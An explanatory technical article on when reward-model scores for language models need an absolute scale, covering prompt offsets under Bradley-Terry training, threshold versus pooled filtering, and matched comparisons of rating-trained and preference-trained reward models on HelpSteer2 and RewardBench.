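# When Reward Scores Need an Absolute Scale: Filtering, Thresholds and Calibration in Language-Model Training

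## Which uses of a reward score need a level and which need only a ranking

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction. It takes the prompt and response together as input and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, in which the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single value instead of the next word.

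Reward models learn from two kinds of judgement, made by humans or often by another AI system. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt the judge liked better, and a rating label grades a single response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same responses. Annotators graded each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and other qualities, then placed each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). A preference-trained reward model learns from the pairs, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry loss, while a rating-trained reward model learns to predict the grade. Developers mostly train on preferences, but Lambert points out that the preferred response is often incorrect, even though it is better than the other one.

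Several procedures use reward scores. In best-of-n, a language model writes n responses to one prompt and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Dataset filtering keeps part of an existing collection of prompts and responses for training. A developer can keep the highest-scoring fraction of the whole collection, which is called pooled selection, or keep every response whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. An application can also apply a threshold to a single response, showing it if its score is high enough and withholding or regenerating it otherwise. In rejection sampling, a developer samples many responses, keeps those that the reward model scores highly, and trains the language model on them. In reinforcement learning from a reward, the reward model scores responses that the language model writes during training, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses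 more likely.

Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. Pooled selection may compare a response to a tax question with a response to a request for a poem, and a threshold applies the same cutoff to both, so it matters whether a score of 2.0 means the same quality for each. Scores are on an absolute scale if equal scores mean equal quality whatever the prompt. Preference training does not ensure this, because its loss depends only on differences between scores under one prompt. The scores can therefore include a prompt offset, an amount that raises or lowers the scores of all responses to one prompt equally. In *Poolwise*, a protocol for testing how well reward models select data across prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) write the shifted score as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y is the response and c is any function of the prompt alone. For two responses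 to the same prompt, c(x) cancels in the difference between their scores, so comparisons within a prompt cannot reveal it.

### Two prompts and six responses

Suppose the three responses to prompt A score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and the three responses to prompt B score 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Best-of-three picks the 2.0 for A and the 1.5 for B. Keeping the top two of all six responses picks the same pair, and so does keeping every response that scores above 1.2.

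Adding 3 to every score for B makes them 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Best-of-three still picks the same responses. The top two in the pool are now both responses to B, so A's best response is dropped even though its score has not changed. All three responses to B now pass the threshold of 1.2, including the one that used to score −0.5, along with the response to A that scores 2.0.

The offset does not change the order of the responses to a prompt. A pooled rule still keeps the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, and the offset changes only how many it keeps from A and from B. The offset may also be correct. If B's responses really are much better than A's, the shifted scores are right, and the original scores led the rule to keep a response to A that it should have dropped. Determining which scores are right requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings of the responses to both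 prompts.

### What each operation requires of the scores

Scores can also differ by a single constant added across all prompts, by a positive factor that multiplies each prompt's scores and varies between prompts, or by a single increasing function, such as the exponential, applied to all scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the common operations that a prompt offset disturbs, and the same kind of arithmetic shows which operations these other changes disturb.

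| Operation | One constant for all prompts | Prompt offset | Rescaling per prompt | One increasing transformation of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair comparison: which of two responses to a prompt scores higher | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Size of the gap between two responses to a prompt | Same | Same | Changes | Can change |
| Best-of-n | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Keeping the top fraction of a pool | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
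| Fixed threshold | Can change, unless the threshold moves too | Can change | Can change | Can change, unless the threshold goes through the same function |
| Mean score over a prompt set | Moves by the constant | Moves by the average offset | Can change | Can change |
| Difference in mean score between two models on the same prompts | Same | Same: offsets cancel | Can change, even in sign | Can change, even in sign |
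| Number of prompts on which one model outscores another | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Exponentiating all six original scores, as in the last column, changes which responses pass the threshold but not which ones pooled selection picks. A's scores become 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and B's become 4.48, 1.65 and 0.61. The top two responses stay the same because an increasing function keeps the whole pool in order. But four responses now pass the threshold of 1.2 instead of two, and raising it to 3.32, the exponential of 1.2, restores the old result. Pooled selection therefore needs only a ranking, provided that the ranking runs across prompts. A threshold also needs a given score to mean the same thing when the prompts or the data set change. Calibration, which is agreement between a score and an outside quantity such as the probability that a response is acceptable, would supply that meaning.

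The share of responses that a fixed cut-off keeps can vary widely between datasets. For each of six released reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the score that kept 30 percent of the responses on one half of the prompts in HelpSteer, a set of rated responses. For five of the six models, the same score kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half and 46 to 60 percent on the successor set, HelpSteer2. The two sets differ in where the responses came from and how people rated them, so part of the increase may reflect better responses rather than a shifted scale. Whatever the cause, a developer who had tuned the cut-off on HelpSteer would have kept far more of HelpSteer2 than planned. Pooled selection fixes the share it keeps, but the quality of the kept responses then rises and falls with the pool.

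Unlike an offset, rescaling changes the gaps between scores. Multiplying A's original scores by 5 gives 10, 5 and 0, and the top two responses in the pool then both come from A. Shifting A's scores back down would not fully undo this, because neighbouring responses to A are now 5 points apart instead of 1. In preference training with the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one response to the other, so the loss constrains the spacing of the scores but leaves their level entirely open.

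Comparing two language models by their mean reward over the same prompts takes more than a ranking of the responses to each prompt, but it does not need a level, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt shifts both means equally. Suppose the first model's responses to prompts A and B score 1.0 and 1.5, and the second model's score 2.0 and −0.5. The first model leads by 1.25 to 0.75. If 3 points are added to every score for B, it leads by 2.75 to 2.25, and the difference is still 0.5. Other changes that preserve the ranking within each prompt can reverse the result. If A's original scores are multiplied by 5, the second model leads by 4.75 to 3.25, and if all the original scores are exponentiated, it leads by 4.00 to 3.60. Counting the prompts that each model wins gives a draw in every case. Offsets also cancel in reinforcement-learning algorithms that judge each response against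 others to the same prompt.

The offsets no longer cancel when the two models answer different prompts, so one model can score higher because its prompts have higher offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned four mixes of prompts to five small language models, twenty times, and ranked the models by mean raw score. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments, depending on the reward model. Some of these differences may be sampling noise, but two of the mixes were the longer and shorter halves of the prompts, and reward scores vary with prompt length. All 17 released reward models in that check gave lower mean scores on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the halves. For ten of the 17, the drop was clearly larger than the drop in human ratings.

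None of the changes in the table affects pair comparison, which limits what the usual tests of reward models can detect. Common benchmarks such as RewardBench measure within-prompt accuracy, the share of response pairs under one prompt that the reward model puts in the right order. Adding the same offset to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change that share. Two reward models can therefore tie on such a benchmark even though filtering the same pool with each would keep quite different parts of it.

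### Two procedures called rejection sampling

Some procedures called "rejection sampling" need a reward level, while others need only a ranking. The name comes from statistics, where one draws samples from a convenient distribution and uses a test to accept or discard each one, so that the accepted samples follow another distribution that is hard to sample directly. Papers on training language models from human feedback use the name more loosely, usually to mean taking the best of n responses or the top k of n, according to *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. Lambert describes the common core as four steps: choose prompts, generate several responses to each, rank the responses with a reward model, and fine-tune the language model on the top ones. When an application uses best-of-n to answer a user, it skips the fine-tuning.

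*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) needs only a ranking of the responses to each prompt. It samples K responses to every prompt in a batch, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response to each, and repeats the process with the improved model. A batch of b prompts therefore always yields b training examples. Because the method never compares scores across prompts, shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change which responses it keeps. Dong and colleagues count it as an advantage that selecting by rank makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the reward. They also treat each prompt separately because the prominent way of building reward models relies on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

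Alternatively, a developer can keep every response that scores above a cut-off. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) did this for machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Their language model produced many translations of each source sentence, a reward model scored them, and fine-tuning used only translations that scored above a threshold τ. They repeated the fine-tuning with rising thresholds taken from 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on scores normalized to run from 0 to 1. On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward, reported on a scale of 0 to 100, was 70.9 after ordinary supervised training, 71.9 after training on the new translations without a filter, and 77.8 after four rounds of filtering. These averages are weak evidence that the cut-off treated all sentences alike, because they came from the same reward model that did the filtering.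 Human raters did prefer the resulting translations to the supervised baseline's. Still, the method relies on a score of 0.8 meaning much the same across source sentences, because a sentence with a low offset contributes few examples or none.

Lambert also describes a pooled version, which keeps the top K prompt-response pairs overall. Lambert's example has five prompts with four responses each. The per-prompt rule keeps the best response to each prompt, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The pooled rule with K = 5 keeps a second response to the third prompt, which scores 0.7, and none from the fifth prompt. Adding 0.3 to every score for the fifth prompt would put two of its responses in the top five and leave none from the first prompt. With one prompt and K = 1, the two rules select the same response.

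Offsets don't affect which response is best for a prompt, but keeping the best one means keeping a response even when all of them are bad. If B's responses in the two-prompt example were poor enough to score 3 points lower, the per-prompt rule would still train on the best of them, at −1.5, whereas the threshold of 1.2 would drop the prompt. Developers who want to exclude such prompts need scores with a level.

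Some rewards have an absolute scale by construction. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, a 1 means the same thing on every problem. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then selects the same responses, according to *Beyond Human Data* (2023).

Wang and colleagues say that developers using a rating-trained reward model can filter responses by an absolute threshold or by the highest score among several responses to the same prompt, but that those using a Bradley-Terry model can filter only by relative score. They explain that a rating-trained score gets its meaning from the grades, where 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful, while a Bradley-Terry score has no set range and makes sense only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the prompt. The rule seems right about what each kind of training guarantees, but it does not show that the level of a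 Bradley-Terry score is useless. A Bradley-Terry model may still give higher scores to prompts with better responses, even though its loss does not require it to.

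## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

In the Bradley-Terry model, if r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any gap to a number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. People have long used it to rank players from their match results.

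To train a reward model this way, a developer minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the labelled pairs, where y₁ is the response the judge preferred. If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the loss on that pair is 0.313. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss.

The same goes for any prompt offset c(x). If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

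So r and r′ have the same loss on every dataset of such pairs. The proof doesn't use the sigmoid, so the result holds for any loss that depends only on the gap. It also holds with labels of preference strength, such as the "much better" labels that Wang and colleagues collected, as long as the loss uses them to set the size of the gap.

### One free constant for every prompt

In Lambert's textbook version of this fact, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In a tennis league, that constant is usually all that the match results leave undetermined. Preference data leave far more undetermined, as a graph of the comparisons shows.

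Pairwise comparisons form a graph in which each response is a node and an edge joins any two responses that judges have compared. With enough judgements on an edge, the gap between the two scores can be calculated from the share of wins. For example, a response that wins 73 percent of the time scores 1 point higher than the other. Adding up the gaps along a path gives the gap between any two responses that the path connects, so setting one score in a connected part of the graph determines all the others in that part. Fang and colleagues state that if the whole graph is connected, a single constraint, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, makes the scores unique.

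When judges compare only responses to the same prompt, no edge connects responses to different prompts, so each prompt is a separate component with its own free constant. In the earlier example, prompts A and B had three responses each. Comparisons can fix two gaps under each prompt, four in total, which leaves two constants undetermined among the six scores. In a dataset of 100,000 prompts, at least 100,000 constants are undetermined.

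More data of the same kind does not help. More judges, more pairs per prompt and more careful labels improve the estimates of score differences between responses to the same prompt, but they don't link responses to different prompts. New prompts don't help either, because each adds its own undetermined constant.

Linking prompts A and B by comparing a response to one with a response to the other would remove one of the two constants. On the original scores, A's best response scores 2.0 and B's best scores 1.5, so A's should win 62 percent of the comparisons between them. If B's scores are really 3 points higher, A's should win only 8 percent. A few dozen judgments of those two responses would be enough to tell which is the case. To connect N prompts, a developer needs at least N − 1 such links.

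Real preference data are too sparse to determine even the gaps between scores in this way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each response typically appears in only one comparison. The winner has therefore never lost, and if every response had a separate free score, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. Reward models avoid this because a single network scores all responses, so what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. This sharing also gives each prompt's scores an overall level.

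### Where the level comes from in practice

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes each prompt as having, in principle, its own Bradley-Terry model, and a reward model as merging them all into one set of parameters. The network turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A final layer, the scoring head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

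A two-feature example shows the effect of this sharing. Suppose the score is 2 points if the response is correct, plus w points if the prompt is about tax. Comparisons between correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt, on any topic, determine the 2 points. They contain no information about w, because both responses share the prompt's topic. Now take one prompt whose responses are all correct and another, on the same topic, whose responses are all wrong. Their scores correctly differ by 2 points, although no judge compared the two sets, because the model learned the weight on correctness from comparisons within other prompts. If training starts w at a random value and nothing else acts on it, w keeps that value, and every response to a tax question gets a bonus or penalty unrelated to quality. If the developer penalizes large weights, w shrinks towards zero.

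The scoring head of a real reward model behaves similarly. Hong and colleagues derive that each training pair changes the head in proportion to the difference between the hidden states of the pair's two responses. Under plain gradient descent, the head therefore keeps its random starting weights in any direction in which the hidden states of responses to the same prompt never differ. The analogy with the toy model is loose because training also changes the hidden states. The loss pushes the hidden states of the two responses in opposite directions by equal amounts, but the same parameters produce both, so their average also moves. Two training runs that differ only in their random start could therefore produce models that rank the responses to every prompt in the same order but differ in which prompts' responses they score higher.

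An offset that the data leave undetermined can still be informative, to the extent that the features separating good from bad responses to one prompt also separate good from bad across prompts. Length can be an exception. If judges tend to prefer the longer of two responses, a network that learns to score length will put most responses to a request for an essay above most responses to a request for a date. It is important to measure what the offsets contain, because the prompt accounts for roughly a third to two-thirds of the variation in scores in the released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested.

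Developers can also choose a level through regularization, a penalty added to the loss. Fang and colleagues describe ridge penalties, which grow with the sum of the squared scores, as a way to guarantee a unique solution. If every response had its own free score, the penalty would make each prompt's scores average zero, because shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss and the sum of their squares is smallest at that average. The scores would then rate the responses to A and B as equally good on average, whatever their actual quality.

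Hong and colleagues use a milder penalty, the square of the mean score in each training batch. They introduced it to curb extreme scores, which they blame for reward models failing on new prompts and responses despite fitting their training data. A batch mixes many prompts, so the penalty doesn't force each prompt's scores to average zero. Over random batches of b pairs, its expected value is the square of the overall mean score plus the variance of the pairs' means divided by b. The penalty therefore mostly fixes the one constant that all prompts share. It also pulls the score levels of different prompts slightly closer together, again without any information about which prompts have better responses.

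A loss can also depend on the absolute level of the scores and still set the wrong level. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier on single responses, with preferred responses as positive examples and rejected ones as negative, and using its log-odds as the reward. Adding an offset changes this loss, but the log-odds estimate only how likely a response is to be preferred over another response to the same prompt. A mediocre response that wins half its comparisons with mediocre responses should therefore get a score of 0, the same as an excellent response that wins half its comparisons with excellent ones.

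### How ratings fix the level

A rating-trained reward model minimizes the squared error between its score and the rater's grade. Take n responses to one prompt, with scores r₁ to rₙ and ratings h₁ to hₙ, and write eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ for the errors. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error into two parts:

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here a bar marks an average over the n responses, so the mean error ē is the mean score minus the mean rating. The identity holds because the mean of a set of squared numbers equals the variance of the numbers plus the square of their mean. An offset shifts every error and the mean error by the same amount, so it leaves the within-prompt part unchanged and affects only the squared gap between the means, which is smallest when the mean score equals the mean rating.

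Suppose raters gave A's three responses, which score 2, 1 and 0, grades of 3, 3 and 0.

| Offset added | Scores | Within-prompt part | Squared gap between means | Total squared error | Bradley-Terry loss, first response preferred to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 0.127 |

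The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in every row, but squared error is lowest at an offset of 1, where the mean score matches the mean rating of 2. The remaining error of 0.67 comes from the spacing of the scores, which no offset can correct.

For two responses, the within-prompt part reduces to (e₁ − e₂)²/4, which depends on the ratings only through the gap between them. A developer who has ratings but trains only on this gap therefore discards their overall level.

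Regression fits the level of the scores to the raters' average, so the scores reproduce any flaws in that average. Raters may, for example, grade each response against the best its prompt allows, or a stricter group may have rated the legal questions. The loss constrains the level only on the training prompts. On a new prompt, the level still depends on how the network generalizes, but the network now generalizes from levels that the data determined.

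### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparisons can also determine the level of the scores if judges compare responses across prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to one prompt, because the Bradley-Terry model was built for random pairings of players and a reward model already has to score any response to any prompt. In an informal account of the work, Sun, Shen and Ton liken same-prompt comparisons to matches between young footballers from the same city, which can't show how those players would do against players from another city.

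Sun and colleagues' formal argument concerns the accuracy of the labels, not the level. They assume that a judge picks the better of two responses with probability σ(β·Δ), where Δ is the true difference in quality and β measures the judge's skill, so close pairs produce more errors. They also assume that the quality of responses to a prompt is Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation s that can vary by prompt. Judges then label 67.5 percent of random pairs under a prompt correctly when βs = 1, and 77.8 percent when βs = 2. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because the difference between the prompts' means adds to the spread, so judges make fewer errors when comparing them. If s is 1 for both prompts and the means lie 3 points apart, the average difference is 3.0 points across the prompts and 1.1 points within either one. Sun and colleagues extend the result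 to any symmetric distribution with a single peak, provided that all prompts share its shape and that a judge's accuracy rises with the difference at a diminishing rate.

Their experiments support the argument. They used responses from six language models to the prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and trained small reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

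To find out why cross-prompt comparisons helped, the researchers varied how much the two responses to a prompt differed. When they paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. When they paired the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, cross-prompt comparisons helped less but did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs, the usual case in practice, differed by about as little as the middle-ranked pairs.

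These results provide little evidence about the level itself. Offsets don't affect best-of-n, so the test could not measure whether scores had become comparable across prompts. The judges were also simulated, with an existing reward model supplying the "true" quality and the simulation adding errors according to the formula above. If that reward model had learned only from comparisons within prompts, the cross-prompt labels would include its arbitrary offsets.

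The simulation also gives judges the same skill β on both kinds of pair, but real people may not be equally skilled at both. Someone choosing between an answer about tax and a poem needs a standard that applies to both, such as how well each serves the person who asked. It is unclear how that standard should rank a flawless answer to a trivial question against a decent attempt at a very hard one, and two judges may disagree. People make such judgements whenever they grade single responses on a common scale, so the task is possible, but a rating scale comes with descriptions of its grades to guide them.

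A modest loss of skill on cross-prompt pairs would cancel their gain in accuracy. Under the Gaussian assumptions, with the prompts' means also Gaussian and s the same for every prompt, the two kinds of pair produce equally accurate labels when the skill on cross-prompt pairs is √(1 − p) times the skill on same-prompt pairs, where p is the share of the variation in quality that lies between prompts. That share is about 26 percent in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, so a 14 percent loss of skill would cancel the gain, or a somewhat larger loss after allowing for noise in the ratings. Cross-prompt labels might still be worth collecting if the loss were greater, because same-prompt labels cannot determine the level, however accurate they are.

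Developers could make the task easier by pairing only similar prompts, such as two questions about tax. The graph needs to be connected, but not every pair of prompts needs a direct edge, so a chain of similar prompts could link the tax question to the poem. The error in the estimated level would grow along the chain.

### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general treatment of this ambiguity. It calls a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wants to compute from the reward function. The data suffice if any two reward functions that would generate the same data also give the same result.

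Comparisons between responses to the same prompt provide enough information for best-of-n selection, but not for selecting the top 30 percent of a pool of responses to different prompts, however many comparisons are collected.

Skalse and colleagues' theorems concern agents that act over many steps, but they also apply to language models if one treats the prompt as the starting state, the response as the sequence of actions, and the score as the total reward. They show that noisy comparisons between complete sequences determine the total rewards up to one constant, provided that some comparisons are between sequences with different starting states, which correspond to responses to different prompts. Without those comparisons, the data would leave a separate constant undetermined for each starting state, which is the prompt offset. Adding such an offset is a form of potential shaping, a family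 of reward changes known to leave the best course of action unchanged, and policy-gradient training has a related tolerance for prompt offsets. If judges can also compare parts of sequences, including an empty one whose total reward is zero by definition, the comparisons determine the last constant too. An outside option similarly gives preference labels a zero by letting judges say whether a response is better than some fixed alternative.

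Their analysis also shows how much the gaps depend on the assumption about judges' errors. If the better response always won, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would produce identical data, and comparisons would reveal only how the responses rank. Noisy comparisons are more informative because they can distinguish a 73 percent win rate from an 88 percent one. But translating those percentages into gaps of 1 and 2 requires that judges' errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that such assumptions rarely hold exactly.

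They also prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, provided that each determines something the other leaves open. Same-prompt comparisons and ratings can meet that condition. Comparisons fix the gaps between the responses to a prompt, and a rating of one response would then fix the level of all of them. But the two kinds of label use different units. A gap of 1 in Bradley-Terry scores means the higher-scored response has a 73 percent chance of winning, while a gap of 1 in ratings means one grade. A developer would have to estimate the conversion between them, which requires two rated responses for at least some prompts.

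## Rating-trained and preference-trained reward models on matched data

Ratings can set the level of a reward model's scores, but developers might avoid them if rating-trained models ranked responses less accurately. According to Wang and colleagues, no earlier public dataset allowed a fair comparison because each had only one kind of label. A difference between two reward models could therefore come from their prompts and responses rather than the kind of label. HelpSteer2 already had ratings for two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues released preferences for the same pairs and trained reward models on both kinds of label.

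### The same responses with both kinds of label

Three to five annotators worked on each pair. They saw both responses together and graded each one before stating a preference. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid, and the researchers left that label out of training.

For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

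All the reward models started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The rating-trained models minimized squared error, either on all five grades or on helpfulness alone. Each preference-trained model used one of three losses. Let d be the preferred response's score minus the other response's score, and let m be the strength of the preference (1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better).

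- Plain Bradley-Terry: −log σ(d)
- Bradley-Terry with a margin: −log σ(d − m)
- Scaled Bradley-Terry: −m log σ(d)

The margin loss requires a larger score gap when annotators had a stronger preference, while the scaled loss counts a strong preference as if it appeared three times in the data. If the reward model correctly orders a pair labelled "much better" with a gap of 1, the standard, margin and scaled losses are 0.31, 2.13 and 0.94. If it orders the pair wrongly by 3 points, they are 3.05, 6.00 and 9.15. The margin loss therefore still substantially penalizes correctly ordered pairs whose gap is too small, while the scaled loss puts more weight on large errors. All three losses depend on the scores only through their difference, d, so none of them sets an absolute level for the scores.

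The scaled loss also makes the gap between two scores depend on both how often a response wins and how strongly judges prefer it. Suppose half the judges find the first response much better and the other half find the second slightly better. Plain Bradley-Terry would fit a gap of 0, because each response wins half the time. The scaled loss would fit a gap of log 3, or about 1.1.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat contrasts good responses with bad ones, and Chat-Hard contrasts great responses with good ones. Safety tests the choice between refusing an unsafe request and complying with it, and Reasoning tests whether correct mathematics and code score above incorrect versions. The overall score is the mean of the four category accuracies.

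| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all five qualities | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
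| Helpfulness ratings, then plain Bradley-Terry | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then Bradley-Terry with a margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on preferences scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them, including the strength of preferences.

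Most of the differences in the table are too small to support a finer ranking. With 2,985 pairs, sampling error alone is about half a point for a single model. When the researchers removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained their 93.7 model, it scored 93.3. They also reported the checkpoint of each model that scored highest on RewardBench, which inflates every score in the table. The 1.5-point deficit of plain Bradley-Terry is more likely to be real than the 0.3-point deficit of the scaled version.

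The evidence that ratings and preferences complement each other is somewhat better, because it comes from several runs. Training on ratings first and preferences second gave 93.7, while the reverse order gave 92.2, below ratings alone. Replacing the annotators' preferences in the second stage with preferences derived from the ratings gave 92.9. The annotators' preferences therefore seem to contain information about how responses rank that the ratings lack.

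Wang and colleagues also trained models that read both responses together and named the better one. These scored 88.1 when they wrote a justification first and 90.0 when they gave only the verdict. Every model that scored one response at a time did better than both. On this small dataset, at least, pairwise labels worked better for training a pointwise scorer than for training a pairwise judge.

### What preference training did to the rating scale

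The two-stage model's scores started on the 0-to-4 rating scale but moved off it with preference training. For the final model, the researchers extrapolated the weight change from preference training by a factor of 1.52, which raised the RewardBench result to 94.1. The final model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.50 to 2.654.

Wang and colleagues cite this range to support their rule that only rating-trained models suit filtering by an absolute score. The range does show that the scores can no longer be read as grades, but pooled selection depends only on their order across prompts, which a change of range doesn't necessarily change.

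They also observe that a response scoring −15 is equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one in its pair, and infer that one cannot tell from the score alone whether a response is good. Even a perfect absolute scale would have a score at which both are equally likely, because "chosen" and "rejected" are relative labels. In Chat-Hard, for instance, the rejected response is good.

The case for rating-trained scores is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues call the scores well calibrated because they typically fall between 0 and 4, the range of the raters' grades, but a model that gave every response a 2 would also pass that test. A stronger test would compare the predicted grades with the raters' grades over many prompts. Another, which Wang and colleagues did not run, would filter a dataset with each kind of model and train on what is left.

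### A much larger gap in smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two sets of labels and found that training on ratings worked much better. They trained two reward models, one on ratings and one on preferences, from each of 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. The rating-trained model scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model that Wang and colleagues used, the rating-trained model scored 83.2 and the preference-trained model scored 68.7.

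Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as models get stronger, and that the two methods could perform equally well at 70 billion parameters. This would reconcile the two studies, but their own results give it little support within the sizes they tested. The rating-trained version led by an average of 16 points among the 21 models with more than 6 billion parameters and 9 points among the 19 smaller ones. Ahrabian and colleagues cite gemma-2-9b-it as a strong model with a small gap, but its gap was 15.8 points.

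Some of the preference-trained models may have failed to train. Falcon3-7B-Instruct scored 50.6 on Chat, where guessing would give 50, while its rating-trained version scored 96.6. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training. Reward models of this size can learn far more from preferences, since Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *WILDREWARD* that the preference-trained Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores 93.1 on RewardBench. The low scores probably reflect the difficulty of training small models on 6,766 pairs more than any general weakness of preference labels.

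The rating-trained models also had more data. Cleaning removed about a third of the pairs from the preference set, including those without a clear winner. A rating-trained model can still learn from such a pair, because two responses that both deserve a 3 are both examples of a 3. In both studies, the rating-trained models also went through their data twice and the preference-trained models once, so counting repeats, they trained on about 40,000 graded responses against 13,500 responses in pairs. A second pass might not have helped the preference-trained models, since Wang and colleagues found that they overfitted after the first.

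Ahrabian and colleagues used only the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the strength of preferences. Scaling the loss by preference strength added 1.2 points in the 70-billion-parameter experiments, so it is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap by itself, though it might help smaller models more. The rating-trained models had another small advantage because they also benefited from preference labels. They predicted five grades, which the researchers combined into one score using the weights that ordered the most validation preferences correctly.

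The two studies suggest that ratings are the safer choice for a small model and a small dataset, and that the choice matters much less for a large model with a loss that uses preference strength. This applies only to ranking responses to the same prompt, because prompt offsets do not affect RewardBench accuracy. A reward model could lead another by 15 points on RewardBench and still be worse at choosing which responses to keep from a mixed dataset. Neither study tests the absolute scale. Testing it requires matched training runs that also measure selection across prompts, which the next section covers.

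### How far annotators agree

A score level learned from ratings can be no better than the ratings. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Labels | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Preferences, before cleaning | 0.489 |
| Preferences, after keeping the three most similar and dropping pairs with a wide spread | 0.843 |
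| Preferences, after also dropping pairs that average zero | 0.878 |
| Helpfulness ratings, after cleaning | 0.791 |

Keeping the three closest of up to five preferences raises agreement by construction, and so does deleting the pairs that annotators found hardest to separate. The last two rows are therefore not evidence that people compare responses more reliably than they grade them. The raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how well two people agree on which response is better and by how much, but there is no raw figure for the ratings to compare it with.

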